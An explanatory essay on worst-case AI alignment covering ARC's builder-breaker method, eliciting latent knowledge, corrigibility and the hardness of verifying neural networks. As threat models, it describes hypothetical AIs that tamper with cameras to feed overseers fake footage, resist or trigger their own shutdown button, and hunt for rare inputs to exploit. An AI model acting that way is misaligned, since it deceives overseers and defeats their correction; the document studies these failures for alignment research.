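# Ill-posed and computationally hard problems in worst-case AI alignment

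## Worst-case alignment problems and what it takes to state one

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them want. Training a modern system means adjusting billions of numbers until the system scores well on some measure, and nobody chooses how the resulting network computes its answers. A good score therefore does not establish what the system is aiming at. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, uses the term "intent alignment" for the goal of training models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise manipulate and deceive.

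Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, in which researchers look for bad behaviour and test ways of reducing it. In a smaller body of theoretical work, called worst-case alignment, researchers look for a training method that works whatever the trained model is like inside. The central problems of worst-case alignment remain unsolved, and it is often hard to tell whether they are very difficult or whether nobody has yet said exactly what a solution would be.

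### Solving alignment in the worst case

The approach owes most to Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who now directs ARC. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) calls an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such a system depends on facts that are hard to settle in advance, such as how neural networks generalise and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out, so that nobody can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. The method must also be competitive, meaning that it takes only slightly more resources than building an equally capable system with no regard for alignment. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because a system too weak to deceive anyone would count as a solution.

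This is a very high bar, and Christiano allows that the task may be impossible. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that at least appears to work at 25–50%. The approach is attractive partly because it can be faster. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than measuring how it behaves in practice, and a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in toy cases simple enough to reason about on paper. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, also fear that a strategy good enough for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, guesses at a 20–30% chance that existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's theoretical work as a backup for that case.

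### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research process as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker replies with a test case that describes one way the model and its surroundings could be. The builder says what a well-behaved model would do in that case, and the breaker describes a badly behaved one that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then challenge the breaker's story by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions. If the story turns out to be inconsistent, the breaker needs a new one; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

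Suppose the builder proposes to rely on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions, people score the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos score well. In the breaker's story, as Christiano tells it, the AI has a more accurate model of the world than the people scoring the videos. Under some of the available plans, the AI quietly gathers resources, takes over the cameras and feeds them fake footage. That footage can look better than any real future, so the search picks such a plan. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. The story rules the method out regardless of the odds, because in this game a failure story only has to be consistent with what people know about the world.

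A breaker's story must still be plausible, which means it can be strange but can't contradict itself. Christiano tested a later proposal, which searches only for models of the world that people can understand, by imagining an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. Such an AI could read its future data directly from the simulation and would never need a concept like "person" or "camera". This story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot simulate, atom by atom, a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano repaired it by supposing only that the AI thinks in terms lower-level or stranger than human ones, and the objection to the proposal still held.

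In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method won money if it handled every counterexample on a published list, so that the breaker would have to invent a new one. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. With honourable mentions the total came to $274,000, but nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC awarded the prizes at its own discretion and told entrants that the rules "aren't fully precise". The research problem is also not fully precise, since it relies on a referee to judge solutions where a mathematical problem would have a definition.

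### Two senses of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" is much older in the theory of algorithms, where it refers to inputs. Insertion sort, for example, orders a list by taking each item in turn and sliding it into place among the items already sorted. *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013) gives its worst input as a list in decreasing order, for which the number of steps grows with the square of the list's length. In the best case, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length. For 1,000 different numbers, the worst case takes 499,500 comparisons and the best case takes 999. The algorithm stays fixed while the input varies, and the worst input is something specific that anyone can write down and test.

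In alignment the training method stays fixed and the trained model varies. The worst case is the least favourable model that the method could plausibly produce, placed in the least favourable situation. Christiano acknowledges that this differs from the worst case in algorithm analysis. A theorist can list every node and link of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, whereas a story about the world always leaves something out. He thinks the difference is usually one of degree, since theorists also begin with a vaguely described hard case and seldom need to fill in all of it. That seems right about any single story, but it is less reassuring about all of them together, because nobody has defined which models count as plausible.

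Neither sense requires an enemy. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, separates several reasons for assuming the worst that people tend to conflate. One is that an intelligent opponent is searching for the weak point. Another is a wish for generality, like that of cryptographers who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a scheme that survives total surveillance also works in every easier setting. Christiano assumes the worst mostly for generality, so calling a failure story far-fetched does not by itself answer it.

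Worst-case analysis is pessimistic. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, points out that it can rank algorithms wrongly and steer people away from the one that would serve them best. Similarly, an alignment method could be unfairly rejected for failing only on models that no one would ever train. In the replies to Shlegeris, one machine-learning researcher objects more strongly, expecting most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. For instance, no learning algorithm predicts well on every conceivable source of data. Another commenter answers that this depends on the goal. Good predictions are out of reach in the worst case, but low regret is a sensible goal, where regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The data can be equally adversarial under both goals, so whether a worst-case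 problem can be solved also depends on how success is defined.

### The parts of a problem statement

A complete problem statement specifies a set of instances, a rule for which outputs count as solutions, and limits on information and computation. A worst-case solution is a single method that satisfies the rule on every instance within those limits.

Sorting has all three. The instances are all the finite lists of numbers. The rule is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, with no number smaller than the one before it. The budget could allow the method to see the whole list and make at most 10,000 comparisons when the list has 1,000 entries.

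Small changes to any part of the problem can change which programs solve it. If the output doesn't have to contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always prints "1, 2, 3" solves the problem perfectly. If that requirement stays and the limit is 10,000 comparisons, insertion sort fails because it needs far more than that on a decreasing list of 1,000 numbers. Merge sort, which sorts each half of a list separately and then interleaves the halves, succeeds because it never needs more than 8,977 comparisons on a list of that length.

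If the budget is cut to 8,500 comparisons, the problem is just as clear, but no method that works by comparing pairs can solve it any longer. A thousand different numbers can arrive in 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and the method has to tell all of these apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so 8,500 comparisons can separate at most 2<sup>8,500</sup> orders, while 1,000! is larger than 2<sup>8,529</sup>.

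### Three test problems

Alignment problems rarely have all three parts so well defined. Eliciting latent knowledge, corrigibility and value learning are each weak in a different part.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check. Christiano and colleagues introduce it with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose video looks best to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. The AI could hardly have predicted that video correctly without taking the tampering into account, so in some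 sense it has the information the owner lacks. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer.

The obvious approach is to add a question-answering part, called the reporter, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A direct translator converts the model's picture of the world into human concepts, while a human simulator predicts what a person would say after seeing the same video. Their answers match on every simple scene but differ when a plan is too sophisticated for people to understand.

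ELK is specified more precisely than one might expect. An instance consists of an AI system, its training objective and procedure, and whatever inner workings the training produces. The budget is roughly the computation needed to train and run the original system. The rule forbids the model from giving an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. This part is in doubt because Christiano and colleagues give informal criteria for "knows" instead of a definition, though the verdict in the diamond example is clear.

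Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and shutdown. The standard illustration is a button that switches the system off. For example, an AI might run a warehouse and get credit only for the orders it ships. It can't ship orders while it is off, so if it is capable of planning, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. Its designers might give it equal credit for being off, but then it has a reason to press the button itself when orders look hard to fill. The designers want a system that neither prevents the button from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed, keeps the button working, and does useful work until it is switched off.

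The rule is again in doubt here, but for a different reason. Each demand sounds clear enough alone, but it is uncertain whether one system can meet them all, and whether doing so would amount to what people mean by corrigibility. Even people who work closely together use the word differently. Christiano counts resistance to correction as part of egregious misalignment, so for him corrigibility concerns what a system refrains from doing. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it as deferring to one's future self, which specifies whose judgement the system should follow. A system that always stops when its user presses a button could still fail to meet the second description if it ignores what the user will later think.

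Value learning means inferring what an AI system should pursue on people's behalf from evidence about them, most naturally their behaviour. For example, a person might order dessert every evening and say they regret it every morning. They may want the dessert and not mean what they say, or they may want to eat less sugar and give in to temptation. The right way to help them in one case is the opposite of the right way in the other, and observing more of the same behaviour would not show which explanation is correct.

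Two parts of this problem statement are in doubt. The information in the budget may be too thin to single out the right answer, even with unlimited computation. The rule also requires the person's true values, which presumes that there is a fact about what those are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post describes a proper rule as a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or states of the world, are. The function only has to define the target, so it can be slow and impractical to compute. ARC does not have such a function and calls this the most neglected part of its agenda.

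From the outside, failed attempts at the three problems look much the same. Someone proposes a method, someone else finds a counterexample, and the cycle repeats. But the problems need different remedies. Faster computers and better algorithms don't help a researcher who cannot say what would count as success. Sorting 1,000 numbers with 8,500 comparisons is already clearly defined, so a sharper definition would not make it possible. When an alignment problem resists solution, researchers therefore need to determine whether its goal is undefined or is clear but out of reach.

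## Well-defined problems that cannot be solved efficiently, or at all

A clearly defined problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly. It is intractable if an algorithm exists but needs more computation in the worst case than is feasible. Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI and conclude that nobody can verify, in general, that an AI system is aligned. Some also conclude that alignment is unsolvable. Most of the underlying mathematics is right, but it applies to checking arbitrary systems, which is a different task from building one safe system.

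### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm always stops and gives the right answer for every instance. Only a question that covers infinitely many instances can be undecidable, because for a finite list, a table of the right answers counts as an algorithm, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. So "is this AI system safe?" cannot be undecidable, however hard it may be to answer, but "given any AI system, is it safe?" can be.

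The standard example of a well-defined problem that cannot be solved is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. A program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture in arithmetic stops if there is one and otherwise runs forever, so someone who has waited a year for it to stop still doesn't know whether it ever will. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every program and input.

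Suppose an algorithm H could correctly determine whether any program halts on any input. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

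### Why no program can check every agent

Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse and must never issue the command that unlocks the chemical store. A checker would take the code of any agent and report whether the agent ever issues that command. This problem is well defined, but no such checker exists. The proof is a reduction, showing that any such checker could be used to solve the halting problem.

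1. Take any program M and any input w. The aim is to find out whether M halts on w.
2. Write an agent that works in rounds. In each round it ships one order and then simulates one more step of M running on w, in a sealed-off part of its memory. If the simulated program has just halted, the agent unlocks the chemical store. Otherwise it starts the next round.
3. If M halts after 5,000 steps, the agent behaves perfectly for 4,999 rounds and issues the forbidden command in the 5,000th. If M never halts, the agent ships orders forever and never issues the command.
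4. Give the agent's code to the checker. "Yes" means that M halts on w, and "no" means that it doesn't.
5. Writing the agent is routine and requires no knowledge of whether M halts. A working checker would therefore decide the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

If an agent ever issues a forbidden command, anyone who watches it for long enough will see it happen, but no general method can establish that an agent never will. The question becomes decidable with a time limit, since running the agent for a million rounds shows whether it misbehaves within a million rounds. A checker can also be reliable if it is allowed to answer "don't know", but it will then fail to certify some harmless agents.

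Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to almost any question about a program's behaviour. It covers every property of the function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the usual proof. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any M and w, write a new program that first simulates M on w and, if the simulation finishes, runs Q on its own input. The new program behaves exactly like Q, and so has the property, if M halts on w; otherwise it never outputs anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore again decide the halting problem. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, choose a Q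 that lacks it and swap the answers.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's behaviour. Whether a program has more than 100 lines is easy to check, and the theorem does not cover it because two programs of different lengths can compute the same function.

### Checking a network on every input

These proofs rely on programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which handle a limited amount of text at a time and calculate with limited precision. A finite system could in principle be checked by trying every input, but there are too many inputs to try.

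A network that takes 300 yes-or-no values has 2<sup>300</sup> possible inputs, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, and each additional value doubles that number. A computer that checked a billion billion inputs every second would need roughly 5 × 10<sup>54</sup> times the age of the universe to check them all.

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. "Does this network have a bad input?" is in NP because the bad input is itself the proof, which a computer can check by running the network on it. "Is this network safe on every input?" is the same question with the answers reversed, so it is in coNP, the class of problems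 in which every "no" has such a proof. One bad input refutes a claim of safety, but there may be no comparably short way to confirm one.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that finding a bad input is NP-hard, using a reduction from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a, or b, or not c". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

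The reduction turns any such puzzle into a neural network. Its building block is the ReLU, a common type of unit that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause whose three parts have the values q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and q<sub>3</sub>, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + q<sub>3</sub>)).

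If all three parts are false, y is 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs zero and y is 1, no matter how many are true. A "not c" enters the sum as 1 − c. The network adds the y values of all n clauses, so the total is n only when the input satisfies every clause. If a total of n is the forbidden output, the network is safe on every input exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast checker for all networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, assumes a function that measures how harmful each output is and proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and at least as hard as every problem in that class.

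Katz and colleagues' proof needed some repair, but its conclusion still holds. Their networks accept any number between 0 and 1, so the proof adds a component meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1. As written, this component also lets through an input of ½. The sum max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) is the distance between x and ½, so requiring it to equal ½ excludes every input except 0 and 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) revisits the claim and shows that hardness already holds for networks with a single layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies a bound missing from the argument that the problem belongs to NP.

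NP-hardness implies intractability only if P and NP are different classes. Most computer scientists expect that they are, but the question was still open in late November 2026. Some other limits hold either way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a result that verifying even simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer, the design behind current language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. Problems that hard provably have no efficient algorithm. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi) proves a limit on communication in a model where people and AI systems must approximately agree on a number of objectives. With enough participants or objectives, the amount of communication required becomes an obstacle that no amount of computing power removes.

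All the hardness results concern the worst instances, and typical ones can be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre. Each has 300 ReLUs, which can be active or inactive, so a naive solver might have to examine 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. For 42 of the networks, they showed that the output is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This took under eight hours in total, and the solver split the problem into cases only 52,080 times.

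The solver ran out of time on one other property for every network it was tried on, and on another for four of the 45 networks. It also found a real error in one network, which the developers then planned to retrain. Because of rounding errors, the results were not strict proofs. The experiment still shows that a solver can give a useful answer about a particular network even when the worst-case running time is astronomical. It does not show that large networks are easy to verify, because these networks were tiny compared with a modern language model.

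### What the alignment theorems prove

Theorems about verifying alignment must start from a precise definition of alignment. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume a judge, a computable function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They set aside the question of where the judge would come from. They prove that no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary AI, whether the judge returns "true" on every input. As they acknowledge, this is Rice's theorem applied to AI.

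Melo and colleagues propose building systems that always halt, rather than concluding that alignment is impossible. They argue that this makes alignment and other properties decidable. That is true if the inputs also have a fixed length, since L bits allow only 2<sup>L</sup> inputs to check, but halting alone isn't enough. For example, a program could take a whole number n, simulate M on w for n steps, and give an unacceptable output only if M has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives an unacceptable output means deciding whether M halts on w, which is the halting problem.

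They also describe a much simpler remedy, in which a judge inspects every output and the system replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless one it accepts. For any AI that halts, the combined system is aligned by construction, though it may often be useless. Building an aligned system is therefore easy even in the setting where verification is undecidable, because assuming a perfect judge removes most of the difficulty. This filter checks one output at a time. If an agent runs a model in a loop, a series of acceptable outputs could add up to an unacceptable plan, so the judge would have to assess the whole series.

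Agarwal also assumes a precise target, a function that gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1. A system counts as aligned if its score is high enough. The function must have a mathematical definition, which Agarwal does not supply, but it need not be computable. The main result is that no verifier can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned system) and tractable (running in polynomial time) at once. Any two of these properties are possible together. For example, a verifier that certifies every system is complete and tractable.

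Agarwal's computational argument correctly applies Rice's theorem to systems with unlimited memory. For ordinary networks, Agarwal relies on Katz and colleagues to claim that checking any non-trivial alignment property is hard, which is too strong. For example, "the output is positive when every input is zero" is non-trivial because it is true of some networks and false of others, but running a network once is enough to check it. Katz and colleagues proved hardness for questions about a whole range of inputs, and Rice's theorem has no counterpart that covers every property of a feedforward network.

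The rest of the argument is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them when only one is aligned. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. This is correct if the verifier can only run the system and observe its outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including the parameter θ, so the verifier can check alignment with a single comparison of θ to 0.05. The theorem therefore applies to testing by running the system, not to methods like Katz and colleagues', which use the network's parameters.

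Agarwal supports the theory with an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square region. A fast and sound method certified the property on a box covering 49% of the region but could not certify it on one covering 64%. This is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier, because an exact check of the entire square takes at most 529 easy calculations. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear within each piece. Either the fast method's estimates were too loose, or the network, which reached 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, did not have the property.

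Gumbau Mezquita gives the most general definition, in which an alignment property is any set that includes some computable functions and excludes others. The definition is exact, but nothing in it is specific to alignment, since "outputs 7 on input 0" also qualifies. This generality is useful for an impossibility theorem because Rice's theorem will apply to alignment, whatever it turns out to mean, as long as it depends only on a program's behaviour and the programs have unlimited memory.

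Gumbau Mezquita agrees with Melo and colleagues that an exhaustive search decides the safety of any one fixed, finite system, but objects that a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite system. The objection relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. The theorem only rules out an algorithm that handles every sentence. A particular safety property corresponds to one sentence, which may well have a short proof.

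The paper makes a similar mistake about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether one rewrite would leave its safety status unchanged, but wrongly concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour eventually stops changing. Suppose that a program counts as safe if it always produces an output and the output is never 7, and that each rewrite adds 1 to all of its outputs. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem because it turns a safe program, one that always outputs 6, into an unsafe one. But a program that starts by always outputting 8 moves on to 9, then 10, and so on, so it is provably safe forever even though its behaviour never stops changing.

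Gumbau Mezquita also applies the theorem to supervision, arguing that an AI capable of overseeing a general AI would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end. Again, although no method can certify every possible supervisor, it may still be possible to certify a particular one.

### From hard verification to unsolvable alignment

Großmann draws the broadest conclusion, that alignment is "not solvable" even when its target is fixed. Großmann bases this on the verification theorems and on evidence that monitoring and training also fail in some cases, but concedes that narrow problems may be solvable and that the theorems do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

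The warehouse agent shows why that concession matters. Suppose all of its commands pass through a small gate that discards any command to unlock the chemical store, and the agent cannot rewrite the gate. The gated agent will never unlock the store. The proof takes one line and concerns only the gate, so it does not require knowing whether M halts. The same gate would work for an agent that can run any program. Gumbau Mezquita's general thesis, that no system expressive enough to count as truly general can be certified, is therefore false for safety properties of this kind.

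The gate works because the forbidden act is a single command, which a short program can recognise. Nobody has a comparable gate for "harms a customer", though the halting problem is not the reason.

Checking a proof is also far easier than deciding whether one exists. Someone who wants a safe system can therefore search for a system and a proof together, and discard any candidate for which the search fails. *LLM2Cert* (2026) separates the searching from the checking. A language model proposes a certificate, a mathematical object that would establish the desired property if it met certain conditions. The software accepts the certificate only after an automated solver or the proof checker Lean has confirmed every condition. The language model does not need to be reliable, because a bad proposal wastes time but does not produce a false guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*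 (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents, with certificates for individual actions. In a trial with planted unsafe actions, these certificates did better than a simple list of banned actions, but they failed the researchers' strictest test.

Undecidability guarantees that such methods, like any sound method, will reject some safe systems, but a developer who needs only one good system can accept this. Showing that alignment is unsolvable would require showing that no system worth building has a proof of safety that anyone could find, and none of these papers does that. Even a proof of safety would apply to the real world only as far as its description of the world was accurate, a limitation that Großmann also raises.

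Großmann replies that AI systems meet an open-ended range of situations, so a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as in typical ones. Even a tiny failure rate adds up when people use a system millions of times. In Yao's example, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 12 days.

Yao's claim that verification remains intractable even with a tolerance of one failure in a billion goes further than the theorem behind it, which covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero failure rate a system could have. For a system with 300 yes-or-no inputs, where every combination is equally likely, that rate is one in 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup>, which is far smaller than one in a billion. Random testing is enough for a tolerance of one in a billion. Three billion independent tests without a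 failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below that level, however complicated the network is. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of the field, likewise treats complete certainty about safety as unattainable and probabilistic guarantees as attainable.

Random testing only covers inputs that arise in the same way as the tests. Yao rightly points out that a capable system with bad aims would search for unusual situations to exploit, so it could find the single bad input in 2<sup>300</sup> that random tests would almost certainly miss. This is a strong reason to want a guarantee for every input, but not to want a method that works for every system. Katz and colleagues' results about aircraft advice covered infinitely many inputs to particular networks. The hardness theorems are about the worst case over networks, and a system doesn't become harder to analyse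 just because it is good at finding edge cases.

The reply is more persuasive when developers can't choose which system they have to verify. A programmer can structure a handwritten program to make a proof easy, as with the gate, but developers who train a neural network have to verify whatever training produces. In worst-case alignment, the breaker may pick a network that is very hard to analyse, such as one that works like an obfuscated program, whose code reveals almost nothing about how it works. A training method that depends on verifying the finished model from its parameters alone could then require solving something close to the general problem.

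Even so, researchers have options that the theorems don't cover. They can change training to favour models that are easier to check, or train a model to produce a proof along with its answer. They can also use the record of how training shaped the model, which is part of the problem statement in ELK, whereas a verifier in these theorems has access only to the finished system. It is still an open question whether any of these options can work at a competitive cost. The answer depends on the models that training produces, so a theorem about all possible programs cannot settle it.

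## Problems without a precise target, and how to recognise them

The theorems about verifying AI systems all start from an exact definition of alignment. "Ill-posed" is a natural criticism of problems that lack one, but the word has a different meaning in mathematics, where a problem with an exact target can still be ill-posed.

### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in the early twentieth century. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ill-posed problems* lists three conditions for a problem to be well-posed. Every possible set of data must have a solution, the solution must be unique, and it must be stable, meaning that a small enough change in the data changes it only slightly. A problem that violates any of these conditions is ill-posed. According to *Inverse and Ill-posed Problems Theory and Applications*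 (Kabanikhin, 2011), Hadamard considered such problems physically meaningless and not worth attention.

That judgement was too harsh. Suppose a sensor records a car's position to within a millimetre, and an engineer wants to know the car's speed. The readings would also fit a car that shakes back and forth by a millimetre about 160,000 times a second, reaching speeds of 1,000 metres per second. The problem is unstable because a tiny uncertainty about position allows an enormous uncertainty about speed, but the car still has a speed, and it is clear what "speed" means.

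The car is an example of an inverse problem, which means working backwards from data to their cause. If z is the unknown cause and A is the process that turns causes into data, the data are u = Az and the task is to recover z from u. Uniqueness fails when two different causes, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, produce the same data, so that Az<sub>1</sub> = Az<sub>2</sub>.

The best-known example is a question that the mathematician Mark Kac popularised in the 1960s, "Can one hear the shape of a drum?" A drumhead vibrates at an infinite list of frequencies, all of which a listener with perfect hearing would know. The list determines the drum's area, but Gordon, Webb and Wolpert (1992), in *One cannot hear the shape of a drum*, proved that it does not always determine the shape, by constructing two differently shaped drums with identical frequencies. *Spectral geometry* (2026) explains that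 each drum consists of seven copies of the same triangle, and that the way the triangles fit together shows how to turn any vibration of one drum into a vibration of the other at the same frequency. Buser, Conway and colleagues (1994), in *Some planar isospectral domains*, found a pair that is even harder to tell apart, because striking each drum at one special point excites each overtone as strongly in one drum as in the other.

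Each of these drums has a definite shape, and the listener already knows every frequency. Looking at the drum would help the listener identify its shape, but a clearer question or a faster computer would not.

Geologists have the same difficulty when they use gravity to find out what lies underground. A solid ball of rock 100 metres in radius has the same mass as a hollow ball of the same rock with an outer radius of about 126 metres and a cavity 100 metres in radius. From outside, any spherically symmetric body pulls as if all its mass were at the centre, so geologists cannot tell the two balls apart from gravity readings taken outside them. *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem* (Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă, 2010) shows that there are infinitely many independent ways to change a distribution of mass without changing the gravity outside it.

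Researchers usually respond by adding an assumption. *Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry* (2026) assumes that the buried mass has a known density and an unknown shape, and relies on a theorem that the gravity data determine the shape when the density is known. Such a theorem also needs some restriction on the shape, because a solid ball and a larger hollow ball with the same centre, density and mass produce the same gravity outside them.

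A more general technique is regularisation, which the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed. It chooses the z that minimises

‖Az − u‖² + αΩ(z),

where the first term measures how badly z fits the data, Ω penalises implausible answers, and α sets the balance between the two. For the car, Ω could penalise abrupt changes of speed, which would exclude the frantic shaking. The answer is then stable, but it is close to the truth only if the car really did drive smoothly.

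Hadamard's conditions are therefore little help in judging whether a problem has a clear target. From here on, "ill-posed" means only that nobody has set a rule for what counts as a solution.

### Missing rules, contradictions and missing data

A client who asks an architect for "a good house" has set an ill-posed problem in this narrower sense. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, uses house design as an example of a problem that begins with no definite test for a proposed solution. The client may mention a budget and a number of rooms, but the architect adds most of the requirements along the way. An architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the floor plan. More computation doesn't help until someone chooses a standard for judging designs, and that choice affects which house results.

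A problem can also be precisely stated but impossible to solve. Suppose three countries all border one another, and a mapmaker must colour each one red or blue so that no neighbours match. All eight possible colourings fail. This problem is overconstrained, meaning that nothing can satisfy all its requirements at once. The mapmaker has to drop a requirement or weaken one, for example by allowing a third colour.

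Contradictions are rarely so obvious in practice. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments settling the final details. The conflicts between the departments' requirements generally became apparent only when the drawings were nearly complete, and the officials then had to agree on compromises.

An overconstrained problem has no right answer, whereas each instance of the halting problem has one, because every program either halts or doesn't.

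Suppose a courier puts two parcels on a scale together and it shows 10 kilograms. The first parcel has an exact weight, but the reading fits 3 and 7 kilograms as well as it fits 5 and 5. Finding that weight from the reading is an underdetermined problem: it has a precise target, but no amount of computation can single it out from the available data. The problems of the drum and the buried ball of rock are underdetermined too. The courier needs a different measurement, such as weighing one parcel alone, or an assumption, such as that the parcels are identical, because weighing both together again would only give the same total.

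Finally, a problem may use a term with no exact boundary and still be easy. If a builder orders "a heap of sand", the supplier can fill the order without knowing how many grains make a heap, because anyone would call a lorryload a heap.

A problem can both lack a precise target and be computationally hard, and the usual terms don't clearly distinguish the two. In *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, Lynch, Ashley and colleagues call a problem "ill-defined" if its essential concepts or criteria are underspecified, open-textured (roughly, vague) or intractable. This grouping may suit their subject, teaching, because a student has to reformulate the problem in every case. But a researcher deciding whether to look for a definition or a faster algorithm needs to separate intractability from the other two.

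Simon's own category of ill-structured problems is similarly broad. He lists six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The next three require that the problem-solver can represent every relevant situation, move and piece of knowledge. The fifth requires an accurate account of how actions affect the real world, and the sixth requires that all of this take only a practicable amount of computation. A game of chess fails the last requirement. The best move is well defined in principle, but no player can calculate it, so players rely on rough estimates and revise them as they play. Simon concludes that a whole game of chess is ill-structured in much the same way as designing a house.

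This makes sense for Simon's purpose, since he was asking whether AI would need new kinds of method to handle ill-structured problems, and he argued that it would not. But chess and house design differ greatly in whether there is a target at all. A chess player who lost could in principle find out which move was the mistake, while if two architects disagree about a house, it may be that neither is mistaken.

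Simon also thinks that most problems start out ill-structured and become well-structured only when someone prepares them to be solved. If he is right, the lack of a rule at the start is no reason to give up on a problem. But preparing a problem partly means choosing which problem to solve.

### Vagueness and the heap

Philosophers call a term vague if it has borderline cases, and the oldest puzzle about such terms is the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) presents a version that starts with 1 million grains, which are obviously a heap when suitably arranged. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. So 999,999 grains make a heap, and so do 999,998. After 999,999 steps, the argument reaches the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

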